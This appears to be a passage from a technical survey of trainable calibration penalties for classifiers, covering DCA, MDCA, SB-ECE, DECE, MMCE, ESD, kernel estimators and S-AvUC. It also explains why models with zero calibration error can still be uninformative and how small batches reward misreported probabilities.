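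It does so by lowering the confidence of a correct prediction. In the lower bin, the correct answer at 0.49 offsets the wrong one at 0.40, so the penalty is smaller when both stay in that bin. ECE already had this incentive, and softening only lets gradient descent follow it.

The temperature $T$ needs to be chosen carefully because it controls how much weight each prediction shares with neighbouring bins. Karandikar and colleagues plot the shares for 15 bins at $T = 0.01$ and $T = 0.0001$. At the higher value, a confidence in the middle of an interior bin has only about 38% of its weight in that bin, and the rest goes to the neighbours. At the lower value, any confidence more than 0.003 from a bin edge has at least 98% of its weight in one bin, so for most predictions the gradient is the same as with hard bins. Correctness is not softened, so $a_i$ is a constant, as it was in DCA.

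For training they used a variant that compares each confidence with the accuracy $A_j$ of the soft bin, instead of comparing two averages:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}u_j(\hat{p}_i)\,\bigl|A_j - \hat{p}_i\bigr|$$

This variant is never smaller than the first, and errors cancel less within a bin. However, it can penalize a calibrated model. Suppose one bin holds equal numbers of predictions at 0.6 and 0.9, and both groups are perfectly calibrated. The bin's accuracy is 0.75 and each confidence differs from it by 0.15, so the penalty is 0.15. Its gradient would wrongly pull the two groups towards each other. The effect is smaller with 15 narrow bins, though blurring widens them again.

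### Smoothing the accuracy as well

In *Meta-Calibration*, Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021) remove the second obstacle too. Their differentiable ECE, or DECE, replaces correctness by a smooth function of the true class's rank. A class's rank is 1 plus the number of classes with larger logits. Counting is a step function, so they use a sigmoid $\sigma$, an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, in its place. If $z_l$ is the logit of the true class and $s$ a scaling factor,

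$$R = 1 + \sum_{j \ne l}\sigma\bigl(s\,(z_j - z_l)\bigr), \qquad \tilde{a} = \max(0,\; 2 - R).$$

When the true class is clearly first, $R$ is close to 1 and the soft accuracy $\tilde{a}$ is close to 1. When it is clearly second, $R$ is about 2 and $\tilde{a}$ is about 0. DECE is then the soft-binned formula with $\tilde{a}_i$ in place of $a_i$:

$$\text{DECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^{N}o_m(\hat{p}_i)\,(\tilde{a}_i - \hat{p}_i)\Bigr|$$

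With DCA, MDCA and SB-ECE, gradient descent can close a gap only by moving the probabilities towards a fixed target. With DECE, it can in principle also close the gap by making a wrong prediction right. In practice, the soft accuracy has a noticeable gradient only when the true class is nearly tied for the highest logit. Bohdal and colleagues set the scaling factor to 100, which gives a true class that trails by 0.01 in its logit a soft accuracy of 0.27, but one that trails by 0.05 less than 0.01. If the true class is third or lower, the maximum with zero usually removes the gradient altogether.

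The bin shares $o_m$ are a softmax of $(w\hat{p} + b)/\tau$, with a separate $w$ and $b$ for each bin. Expanding the squared distance in Karandikar and colleagues' SB-ECE gives a softmax of the same form, with $w = 2\xi_j$ and $b = -\xi_j^2$, because the $\hat{p}^2$ term is the same for every bin and cancels. The formulas therefore give little support to Bohdal and colleagues' claim that their shares improve on SB-ECE, which they say estimates the first and last bins badly because it relies on bin centres, and the real novelty of their method is the smooth accuracy.

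DECE approximates ECE closely. Over 350 epochs of training an 18-layer network, Bohdal and colleagues found that the two had a correlation of nearly 1 and similar average values. They mainly used DECE on validation data to adjust training settings, because they expected a calibration term on the training data to help little and to interfere with learning. When they added it directly to the log loss, the error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.0% to 10.2%.

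### MMCE: comparing predictions in pairs

The oldest of these penalties has no bins at all. Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, start from the fact that, if a model is calibrated, the difference $a - \hat{p}$ averages to zero at every confidence level. It therefore also averages to zero after we multiply it by any function $g$ of the confidence. If the model is not calibrated, some $g$ will give a non-zero average. One that is large near 0.9 and small elsewhere, for instance, would pick up a problem near 0.9. Their maximum mean calibration error, or MMCE, is the largest average that any $g$ in a certain family of smooth functions can produce:

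$$\text{MMCE} = \sup_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(a - \hat{p})\,g(\hat{p})\bigr]$$

Searching over functions sounds impractical, but the family comes from a kernel, a function $k(\hat{p}, \hat{p}')$ that measures how similar two confidences are. For such a family the maximum has a closed form, a sum over pairs of predictions:

$$\text{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(a_i - \hat{p}_i)(a_j - \hat{p}_j)\,k(\hat{p}_i, \hat{p}_j)$$

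Kumar and colleagues use $k(\hat{p}, \hat{p}') = \exp(-|\hat{p} - \hat{p}'|/0.4)$, which is 1 for equal confidences and falls gradually as they move apart. Two errors at similar confidences increase the sum if they are in the same direction and reduce it if they are in opposite directions. In the three-prediction example, MMCE rises from 0.112 to 0.120 as the second confidence goes from 0.48 to 0.52, with no jump at 0.5 because MMCE has no bin edge there. Backpropagation, the step that computes the gradients, again treats correctness as a constant. The double sum adds little computation at the usual batch sizes, and Kumar and colleagues measured at most 10% more training time.

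The MMCE paper explains the benefit by looking at pairs of predictions. Suppose a batch contains one wrong prediction at 0.99 and many right ones near 1. Log loss pushes every right prediction further towards 1. MMCE pairs each right prediction with the wrong one, and these pairs push the right predictions' confidence down. If every training prediction is right, there are no such pairs, and MMCE pushes confidence in the same direction as log loss. DCA has the same limitation.

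Kumar and colleagues prove that, if the kernel is universal, meaning its functions can approximate any continuous function, MMCE is zero only for a calibrated model. They also call MMCE a proper scoring rule. This is misleading because MMCE does not score individual forecasts and is zero even for a model that outputs the overall average frequency for every case.

Most of the experiments used a reweighted version to which the proof does not apply. Because wrong predictions are rarer in training data than in test data, this version gives the wrong predictions in a batch the same total weight as the right ones. If all predictions in a batch have the same confidence $\hat{p}$, the reweighted measure is $|1 - 2\hat{p}|$, which is zero at a confidence of 0.5 whether the model is right 60% or 99% of the time. The reweighting may well reduce overconfidence, but it does so by pushing confidence toward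 values below the training batch's accuracy whenever that accuracy exceeds 50%.

### ESD: running totals instead of bins

SB-ECE needs a number of bins and a temperature, and MMCE needs a kernel width. Yoon and colleagues show that the results depend on these choices and propose a penalty that has none, the expected squared difference, or ESD. Sort the predictions by confidence and keep a running total of $a - \hat{p}$ from the bottom up. For a calibrated model the expected total stays at zero all the way. ESD squares the total at each point and averages:

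$$\text{ESD} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}(\hat{p} \le \alpha)\,(a - \hat{p})\bigr]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\hat{p} \le \alpha)$ is 1 if the confidence is at most $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ runs over the model's own confidences. Squaring a noisy batch average tends to overstate the true square, so the batch estimate subtracts an estimate of the noise, which makes its expected value correct at any batch size.

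ESD still contains a step function, and correctness still depends on an argmax. But ESD has no fixed bin edges, and the step function causes a jump only when two predictions swap places in the ordering. A swap slightly changes two of the $N$ running totals and changes the loss by an amount of order $1/N^2$, whereas crossing a bin edge can change binned ECE by an amount of order $1/N$. This may be why ESD trains well without smoothing.

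"Tuning-free" refers only to settings inside the penalty. The penalty's weight relative to the log loss still has to be tuned, and Yoon and colleagues searched 14 values of it for every method. For MMCE and SB-ECE, they then searched four values of one internal setting. If each value takes one training run, those two methods need about 18 runs and the tuning-free penalty needs 14, which is a smaller reduction than the drastic one the paper claims.

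### Covering the whole probability vector

All of these penalties look only at the top label. With three classes, one can still cut the triangle of possible probability vectors into small cells and use those as bins, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of classes. Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable L_p Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, use a kernel instead. For each case $j$, with probability vector $f_j$, they estimate how often each class occurs among cases with similar vectors, by taking a weighted average of the other cases' labels. The penalty is the distance between that estimate and $f_j$:

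$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left\|\frac{\sum_{i \ne j}k(f_j, f_i)\,y_i}{\sum_{i \ne j}k(f_j, f_i)} - f_j\right\|_p^p$$

Here $y_i$ is the label as a vector, with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ is 1 for absolute differences and 2 for squared ones. The kernel is a Dirichlet density, a standard distribution over probability vectors, so it places no weight on invalid vectors, such as those with negative entries. With two classes it reduces to a Beta density.

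This formula avoids both obstacles. The kernel varies smoothly with the outputs, and the formula uses the labels directly, so it doesn't need to identify the class with the largest probability. Kumar and colleagues had tried a similar formula for top-label calibration as an alternative to MMCE. It used the squared gaps between each confidence and a smoothed accuracy around that confidence.

The remaining setting, the bandwidth, determines how similar two vectors must be to count as neighbours. Popordanoska and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true calibration error as data accumulate, if the bandwidth shrinks towards zero and the density of the model's outputs is sufficiently smooth. They also give a convergence rate of $N^{-1/2}$, but their argument for it relies on results for a fixed kernel. When the bandwidth shrinks, convergence is normally slower, and it slows further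 as the number of classes grows. In a batch of 128 cases with 100 classes, most vectors will have few near neighbours.

### Which surrogates estimate calibration error?

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the quantity it is meant to estimate as the sample grows. Popordanoska and colleagues mark both binned ECE and MMCE as inconsistent, while Kumar and colleagues prove that their estimate of MMCE is consistent. Both are right, because the batch formula converges to MMCE, but MMCE is a different quantity from the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

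Two invented models each give half of their predictions a confidence of 0.70 and the other half 0.72. The first is right in 80% of the 0.70 group and 62% of the 0.72 group, so it is underconfident in one and overconfident in the other. The second is right in 60% and 62%, so it is overconfident in both. In both models, the true gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in each group.

| Measure, with unlimited data | Opposite errors | Same direction |
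|---|---|---|
| True average gap | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ECE with 15 bins | 0 | 0.10 |
| MMCE | 0.016 | 0.099 |
| Square root of ESD | 0.035 | 0.079 |

Binned ECE misses the first model's errors entirely because both groups fall into one bin. MMCE and ESD detect them, since both are zero only at perfect calibration, but their values are small, so they provide little incentive to correct the errors. Kumar and colleagues prove that MMCE with their kernel never exceeds the true gap. No comparable guarantee holds in the other direction, so a low MMCE does not imply a low calibration error. SB-ECE and DECE, with fixed bins and a fixed temperature, converge to a blurred version of binned ECE. Only the kernel density estimator is designed to estimate the true gap itself, and it too needs enough data to distinguish 0.70 from 0.72.

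Some penalties are further from their target. Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, examined auxiliary losses for object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in a picture and attach a score to each box. A common measure of a box's quality is its overlap with the true box, the shared area divided by the area that the two cover together. The detector is calibrated in this sense if boxes with a score of 0.7 have an average overlap of 0.7. An existing penalty called TCD contains the term

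$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|\text{overlap} - \text{score}|\,\bigr],$$

which compares each box with its own score, before any averaging. By Jensen's inequality this is never smaller than the calibration error, and it can be much larger. For a yes/no outcome, the term is simply the absolute difference, the improper loss that pushes probabilities to 0 or 1. If a detector gives a score of 0.7 to boxes that are correct 70% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but the term is 0.42.

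TCD also has a classification term, which the paper prints in the same form but with the inequality reversed. The reversed inequality holds for a term that compares batch averages, as DCA does, but not for the term as printed. Neither version converges to the calibration error. A second penalty has the same structure as TCD, and a third raises the scores of accurate boxes and lowers those of inaccurate ones. The authors therefore conclude that none of the existing auxiliary losses is a consistent estimator.

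Their experiments partly fit the analysis. On a set of street scenes, TCD raised the calibration error of two detectors from 23.3% to 25.0% and from 14.4% to 16.9%, while a kernel estimator adapted to boxes lowered it to 17.3% and 13.1%. They measured these errors with the same kernel estimator they had used in training. But on a binned measure that counts a box as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5, the second detector's error rose from 13.2% to 17.5%. Training with a consistent estimator reduces the calibration error that it estimates, but the result can differ under another definition of a correct box.

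### When smoothing reverses the incentive

A smooth surrogate can also have a gradient that points the wrong way. In 2020 Krishnan and Tickoo proposed a loss called AvUC, for accuracy versus uncertainty calibration. It sorts predictions into four groups according to whether they are accurate or inaccurate and certain or uncertain. A prediction is certain if the entropy $h$ of the model's probabilities is below a threshold; entropy is low when one class gets nearly all the probability. With $n_{AC}$ for the accurate and certain group, and so on,

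$$\text{AvUC} = \log\left(1 + \frac{n_{AU} + n_{IC}}{n_{AC} + n_{IU}}\right).$$

The loss is low if the model is certain when right and uncertain when wrong. Counts have no useful derivative, so the authors replaced each with a sum of smooth terms. An inaccurate but certain prediction with confidence $\hat{p}$ contributes

$$(1 - \hat{p})(1 - \tanh h)$$

to $n_{IC}$, where $\tanh$ is a function that squeezes the entropy into the range from 0 to 1. Training lowers $n_{IC}$, and Karandikar and colleagues noticed that one way to do so is to raise $\hat{p}$. The model then becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Something similar happens to accurate but uncertain predictions, which contribute $\hat{p}\tanh h$: lowering the confidence of a right answer reduces the term.

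AvUC had worked well in Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over their weights, but Karandikar and colleagues found that adding it to ordinary networks produced badly calibrated models. To test their explanation, they treated $\hat{p}$ as a constant during backpropagation. Training could then lower $n_{IC}$ only by raising the entropy, as intended, and the resulting models were calibrated.

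They then redesigned the term. Their soft version, S-AvUC, replaces the confidence factor by a soft uncertainty $t$, which rises from 0 to 1 with the entropy and equals one half at the threshold $\kappa$. If $h^*$ is the entropy divided by its largest possible value,

$$t = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{h^*(1-\kappa)}{(1-h^*)\kappa}\right),$$

and every wrong prediction contributes $(1 - t)(1 - \tanh h)$ to $n_{IC}$. Both factors now fall as the entropy rises. The hard division into certain and uncertain is gone as well, because each prediction counts partly as both. For a wrong prediction with two classes, taking $\kappa = 0.5$ and $T = 1$, the contributions are:

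| Confidence in the wrong answer | Relaxed AvUC | S-AvUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.069 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.040 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

The repair corrects the direction of the gradient, but S-AvUC still does not estimate calibration error. When a calibrated model is 70% confident, it is wrong 30% of the time. Its predictions have the same entropy whether they are right or wrong, so S-AvUC is above zero. The loss reaches zero only for a model that is certain whenever it is right and fully uncertain whenever it is wrong.

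## Can a model with no calibration error still be useless?

Most of the penalties described so far estimate calibration error imperfectly, but a more basic problem would remain even with unlimited data and an exact estimator. Calibration error is zero both for a model that outputs the true probability of every case and for one that always outputs the base rate (the overall frequency of "yes"), like the rain forecaster from earlier.

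### Why merging outputs costs nothing

The argument has three steps.

1. Calibration error depends only on a model's outputs and on the outcomes. Two cases with the same output count as the same kind of case, however different their inputs are.
2. Merging two calibrated outputs into their weighted average leaves the model calibrated. Suppose a calibrated model outputs $p_1$ on a share $w_1$ of the cases and $p_2$ on a share $w_2$. Across both sets of cases, "yes" has the frequency
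$$\bar{p} = \frac{w_1p_1 + w_2p_2}{w_1 + w_2}.$$
If the model outputs $\bar{p}$ for all of them instead, its output still equals the frequency.
3. Merging can continue until only one output remains. That output is the base rate, and the calibration error stays at zero the whole way.

The Brier score also depends only on outputs and outcomes, but each merge of two calibrated outputs raises it by

$$\frac{w_1w_2}{w_1+w_2}\,(p_1-p_2)^2.$$

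*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) proves that a model can replace every true probability with the average of its bin and keep a binned calibration error of zero. With ten equal bins, this raises the Brier score by at most 0.0025, because outputs in the same bin differ by no more than 0.1. Merging outputs that are far apart can raise the Brier score much more, and ECE does not penalize that either.

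In the two-group population from earlier, the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3 and the base rate is 0.6. Merging the truthful outputs gives a third predictor, which always outputs 0.6:

| | Truthful | Overconfident | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for group A / group B | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.99 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.145 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.174 | 0.240 |
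| Log loss | 0.468 | 0.617 | 0.673 |

The constant predictor has the same ECE as the truthful one and a lower ECE than the overconfident one, but it has the worst Brier score and log loss of the three.

A calibrated model with output $f$ and base rate $b$ has a Brier score of $b(1-b) - \text{Var}(f)$. In this example, $b(1-b)$ is 0.24, and the variance is 0.09 for the truthful predictor and zero for the constant one, so their Brier scores are 0.15 and 0.24. Variance can't be negative, so no calibrated model can have a worse Brier score than the constant predictor. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the same holds for the log loss and related losses. Calibration error is equally low for the best possible model and for the worst of the calibrated models.

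High accuracy doesn't imply calibration either. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) points out that a classifier can have the best possible accuracy while putting all its probability on the likeliest class. In the two-group population, such a classifier outputs 1 for one group and 0 for the other, which gives 80% accuracy and an ECE of 0.20.

Whether a user is better off with the overconfident predictor or the constant one depends on the decision. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose probability of disease exceeds some threshold:

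| Threshold | Right decision | Using the overconfident outputs | Using the constant output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | treat both groups | treat A only | treat both groups |
| 0.5 | treat A only | treat A only | treat both groups |
| 0.8 | treat A only | treat A only | treat neither |
| 0.95 | treat neither | treat A only | treat neither |

The constant output leads to the right decision for both groups only at thresholds where they need the same treatment, so the doctor doesn't need a model to tell them apart there. The overconfident outputs lead to mistakes only at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.9 and 0.99. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it favours the overconfident predictor. A doctor who always uses a threshold of 0.2 would still do better with the constant.

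### The same confidence for every image

A constant base-rate predictor is easy to notice in image classification because its accuracy is so low, just 0.1% with a thousand equally common classes. But top-label ECE evaluates only the confidence in the predicted class, so a model can keep its predicted classes and make only the confidence constant.

Chidambaram and Ge did this to the pretrained vision transformer on which they also tested temperature scaling. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 held-out ImageNet images and gave every prediction on the other 40,000 that number as its confidence. They divided the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes. They call the method mean replacement, and they repeated it with five other combinations of network and data. In the table, TS stands for temperature scaling and MR for mean replacement:

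| Network and data | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%), TS | ECE (%), MR | Log loss, TS | Log loss, MR | Brier, TS | Brier, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 85.14 | 2.59 | 0.18 | 0.568 | 1.447 | 0.220 | 0.275 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.33 | 4.97 | 0.28 | 0.886 | 1.855 | 0.287 | 0.355 |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 81.47 | 3.44 | 0.07 | 0.752 | 1.759 | 0.269 | 0.336 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 84.13 | 3.00 | 0.13 | 0.620 | 1.533 | 0.234 | 0.292 |
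| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 93.46 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.219 | 0.385 | 0.100 | 0.126 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 70.20 | 1.71 | 0.20 | 1.114 | 1.979 | 0.410 | 0.506 |

Neither method changes the accuracy. Mean replacement had the lower ECE in all six cases, and its remaining ECE was only the difference between the accuracy on the held-out images and on the test images. Its log loss and Brier score were worse than temperature scaling's every time, and also worse than the unmodified network's. A user of the altered vision transformer would know that about 85% of its answers are right but would not know which ones to check.

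However, the log loss exaggerates the damage from the constant confidence. When the transformer is wrong, the true class gets only 1/999 of the leftover probability, and this even split accounts for about 1.03 of the 1.447. Keeping the network's own relative probabilities for the other classes would give the same ECE and a less conspicuous log loss. The Brier score depends much less on how the leftover probability is divided, and it rises by a quarter on the transformer.

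Chidambaram and Ge list influential papers that reported mainly or only accuracy and ECE, both of which mean replacement preserves or improves. One, from 2019, prompted research on using mixup, a method of training on blended images, to improve calibration. Chidambaram and Ge don't dispute these papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but they argue that new work on calibration should always report a proper loss as well. A ranking measure would also reveal a constant confidence, which cannot rank right answers above wrong ones.

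### Errors that cancel within a batch

DCA is even easier to reduce to zero, because it compares only average confidence with average accuracy. Suppose a model gives half of its predictions a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.55, and 75% of the predictions in each half are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so DCA is zero. ECE is 0.20, because one half is overconfident by 0.20 and the other is underconfident by the same amount. Since both halves are equally accurate, the difference in confidence is misleading, and a user would do better with a constant confidence of 0.75.

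DCA can be zero even when the more confident predictions are less accurate. If the predictions at 0.95 were right 55% of the time and those at 0.55 were right 95% of the time, average confidence and average accuracy would still both be 0.75, but ECE would be 0.40.

MDCA's class-by-class comparison prevents some of this cancellation but not all. In the two-group population, any two outputs with a mean of 0.6 give an MDCA of zero, including the truthful outputs assigned to the wrong groups:

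| | Truthful | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Output for group A / group B | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.9 |
| MDCA | 0 | 0 |
| DCA | 0 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 20% |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Log loss | 0.47 | 1.38 |

DCA penalizes the swap because the swapped predictor is confident and usually wrong. Log loss penalizes it too, so training a network on log loss and MDCA together strongly discourages the swap.

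Liang and colleagues write that DCA, which works on averages, matches confidence to accuracy "without strict constraint on each example", and they see a benefit in how averaging smooths out extreme predictions. It may well do so in training, where log loss acts on each example. But as a measure, DCA is weaker than ECE, and a low DCA is poor evidence that individual confidences are meaningful.

### Subgroups that share a confidence

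ECE also compares averages, but only among cases with similar confidence, so it would catch every mismatch in the DCA examples. It misses errors that cancel among cases with the same output. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a model that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. The model is calibrated, but it might be that everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do. The model would then understate the risk by 40 percentage points for the first half and overstate it by 40 for the second.

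This is the grouping loss in the decomposition of the Brier score. It equals the average squared difference between each case's true probability and the average true probability of all cases with the same output. In the cancer example, the grouping loss is 0.16, and adding 0.08 of noise gives a Brier score of 0.24. The constant predictor in the two-group population also scores 0.24, with 0.09 from grouping loss and 0.15 from noise.

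A model's accuracy may not reveal that its probabilities are wrong. If a model outputs 0.7 for equal numbers of cases with true probabilities of 0.55 and 0.85, "yes" is still the best prediction for all of them. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a classifier of this kind that is calibrated and has the best possible accuracy, yet gives the wrong probability for every case. Recalibration can't fix these errors because it can't separate cases that share an output.

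A proper loss includes the grouping loss but doesn't show how large it is. As Perez-Lebel and colleagues note, a Brier score of 0.15 could come from an optimal model on a noisy problem or from a poor model on a nearly noiseless one. The model's outputs and the observed outcomes are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

Their method sorts predictions into bins by confidence. Within each bin, they use half of the data to fit a decision tree on the network's internal features, which splits the cases into regions with different accuracy. They then measure each region's accuracy on the other half. If a bin at confidence 0.7 splits into two equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss there is at least about 0.01. They correct for sampling noise and for the variation that binning itself introduces. The result is a lower bound, because the tree can miss differences within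 a region.

They applied it to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. On ordinary ImageNet photographs they found little or no grouping loss. On a variant with paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not remove it. After recalibration, one ConvNeXt network was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on the rest. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with grouping loss on five topics it had not trained on and no sign of it on the five it had. These results suggest that calibrated models have large subgroup errors mainly when the data differ from the training data, though a lower bound near zero doesn't prove there are none.

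Another approach is to collect several labels for each case. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, do this for medical images on which experts disagree. If $n$ experts label an image and a share $\hat{\mu}$ of them say "yes", they estimate the squared distance between the model's output $f$ and the true probability as

$$(\hat{\mu} - f)^2 - \frac{\hat{\mu}(1-\hat{\mu})}{n-1}.$$

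The second term corrects for the noise in $\hat{\mu}$. Suppose the true probability is 0.5, the model outputs 0.5, and there are two experts. They disagree half the time, and otherwise $\hat{\mu}$ is 0 or 1, so the first term averages 0.125 even though the model is right. Subtracting the second term, which also averages 0.125, brings the average estimate to zero. Averaged over many images, the estimate gives the sum of calibration error and grouping loss, so subtracting the calibration error leaves the grouping loss. The "true probability" here is the chance that an expert says "yes", which is not necessarily the chance that the patient has the disease.

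### Could training lead to such a model?

Developers do not normally train on calibration error alone. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) describes the calibration losses for image classification as auxiliary terms. *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* frames the task as minimising a loss such as squared error while keeping calibration error below a limit. The true probabilities minimise both a proper loss and the exact calibration error, so a model flexible enough to output them gains nothing by merging distinct predictions. Real networks do not output exactly the true probabilities, and a heavy enough calibration penalty can then give a constant predictor a lower total loss than an informative but overconfident model.

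Without a proper loss, the result of training depends on where it starts. From the overconfident outputs of 0.99 and 0.1, gradient descent on ECE moves towards the true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.3, and keeps the groups apart. But an untrained network often gives nearly the same output for every case. Once that output reaches 0.6, the calibration error is zero and the network can learn nothing more from it. With ten equally common classes, the error can be close to zero before training begins, because an untrained network with logits near zero has a confidence slightly above 10% and is right about 10% of the time.

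Calibration error can also discourage the first steps away from the constant. Suppose training gradually moves the two outputs apart, from 0.6 to their true values:

| Output for group A / group B | Exact calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.234 |
| 0.70 / 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.190 |
| 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.160 |
| 0.90 / 0.30 | 0 | 0.150 |

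The Brier score improves at every step. Calibration error compares each group with its own frequency only when the groups' outputs differ, so it jumps from 0 to 0.29 as soon as they do. Binned ECE also jumps, but only when the groups enter different bins. A smooth surrogate replaces the jump with a slope, but minimizing it still pushes the outputs back towards the constant.

A model with no calibration error can be useless, but there is little evidence that training with a calibration penalty produces such models in practice. Chidambaram and Ge changed the outputs by hand after training, and no published experiment appears to report a calibration penalty driving a network to a constant confidence during training.

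*Disproving the Feasibility of Learned Confidence Calibration Under Binary Supervision* (2025) goes further than the evidence with a "confidence collapse lemma", according to which a model that learns only from right/wrong labels ends up with the same confidence in all its correct answers. The proof starts from the fact that every correct answer produces the same gradient at a given confidence. But a model's confidence depends on the input, not on the right/wrong label, and similar inputs lead to some right answers and some wrong ones. Under the Brier score, the average gradient for cases with accuracy $q$ and confidence $p$ is $2(p-q)$, which is zero only at $p = q$. Groups with different accuracy therefore end up with different confidences, as long as the model can tell them apart.

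Liang and colleagues give some direct evidence against collapse. They trained small two-layer networks on artificial data with a single input and a known probability curve. The network trained with DCA followed the trend of the true curve, while temperature scaling pulled the extreme outputs towards 0.5 and stayed further from the curve. Images of the same class also lay closer together in the features of networks trained with DCA. They showed both results only in plots, without a numerical measure, and included log loss in the training throughout.

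The paper's main results are less informative on this point because the tables list only accuracy and calibration errors, and mean replacement would look excellent on accuracy and ECE. One result hints at errors that an average conceals. On the tissue samples, the worst-bin gap rose mainly because of two networks, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, whose gap went from 0.26 to 0.74 even though DCA lowered their ECE. However, the paper prints the same value, 0.7371, for both networks, which may be a copying error.

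A calibrated but nearly uninformative confidence can also arise without any penalty. Raghu and colleagues had a language model, Gemma 4 31B, work through 201 tasks from Tau2-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents. At each step the model stated the probability that it would eventually succeed, and nearly all of these probabilities were close to 90%, 95% or 100%. Their log loss was 5.66 higher than the log loss from always stating the base rate. A failure after a stated 95% adds a log loss of only 3.0, so most of that excess must come from failures after a stated 100%.

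Recalibrating the statements with a two-parameter curve fitted on other tasks reduced the log loss to 0.008 below that of the constant, but hardly changed how well the statements ranked successes above failures. In this case the model's confidence contained very little information to begin with, rather than losing it in recalibration. Even with its scale corrected, it was barely more useful than the base rate.

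## Why do small batches reward misreported probabilities?

With unlimited data, the constant predictor and the truthful one have the same calibration error. But training computes the penalty on batches of perhaps a hundred cases, where the constant predictor can have a lower error. Even a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has a positive expected ECE on a finite sample, because observed frequencies vary around those probabilities. The forecaster can often lower this expected error by reporting different probabilities.

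### A batch of two cases

Suppose a batch consists of two yes/no cases with true probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 and independent outcomes. A forecaster who knows both probabilities reports them, and they fall into separate bins, so each bin has an observed frequency of either 0 or 1. For the first case, the gap is 0.4 if the answer is "no" and 0.6 if it is "yes", so its expected value is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The second case gives the same figure, so the expected ECE is 0.48.

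Two other sets of reports do better:

- Rounding to 0 and 1 gives 0.40. Each report is exactly right with probability 0.6 and off by 1 with probability 0.4.
- Reporting 0.5 for both gives 0.24. The cases now share a bin, where the gap is 0.5 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. They agree with probability 0.48.

Rounding reports to 0 or 1 lowers expected ECE because, in a bin with one case, ECE is the absolute difference between report and outcome. This is the improper loss described earlier, and its expected value is lowest at 0 or 1. Pooling cases into one bin lowers expected ECE because deviations in opposite directions cancel. On the same batch, expected ECE is therefore lower for reports that are too extreme than for truthful ones, and lowest for reports that are too vague.

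### What changes as the batch grows

The advantage of extreme reports fades quickly as a bin gets more cases. Suppose four cases, each with a true probability of 0.9, share the top bin. Reporting 0.9 for all of them gives an expected gap of 0.131, while reporting 1 gives 0.100. If all the cases get the same report, the expected gap is smallest when that report is the median of the observed frequency, which is 1 here. With $n$ cases in a bin, the median is never more than $1/n$ from the mean, so the best report is close to the true probability when the bin holds many cases.

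Pooling keeps its advantage for longer. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, consider $N$ cases whose true probabilities are $1/N$, $2/N$ and so on up to 1. For $N = 150$, the expected values come to roughly:

| Reports | Expected ECE |
|---|---|
| True probabilities, a bin for each value | 0.33 |
| True probabilities, 15 equal bins | 0.10 |
| 0.5 for every case | 0.03 |

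With $M$ bins, the truthful forecaster's error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{M/N}$ and the constant forecaster's in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Both errors go to zero as $N$ grows, but with 15 bins the truthful forecaster's stays nearly four times as large.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing all the reports in a batch with their average never raises the ECE, whatever the outcomes. After the replacement, binned ECE is the distance between the average report and the overall frequency of "yes". By the triangle inequality, the weighted gaps in the original bins add up to at least that distance. Hartline and colleagues prove the same result for several smoother measures, so removing the bin edges is not enough to remove the incentive to misreport.

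### Offsetting earlier errors

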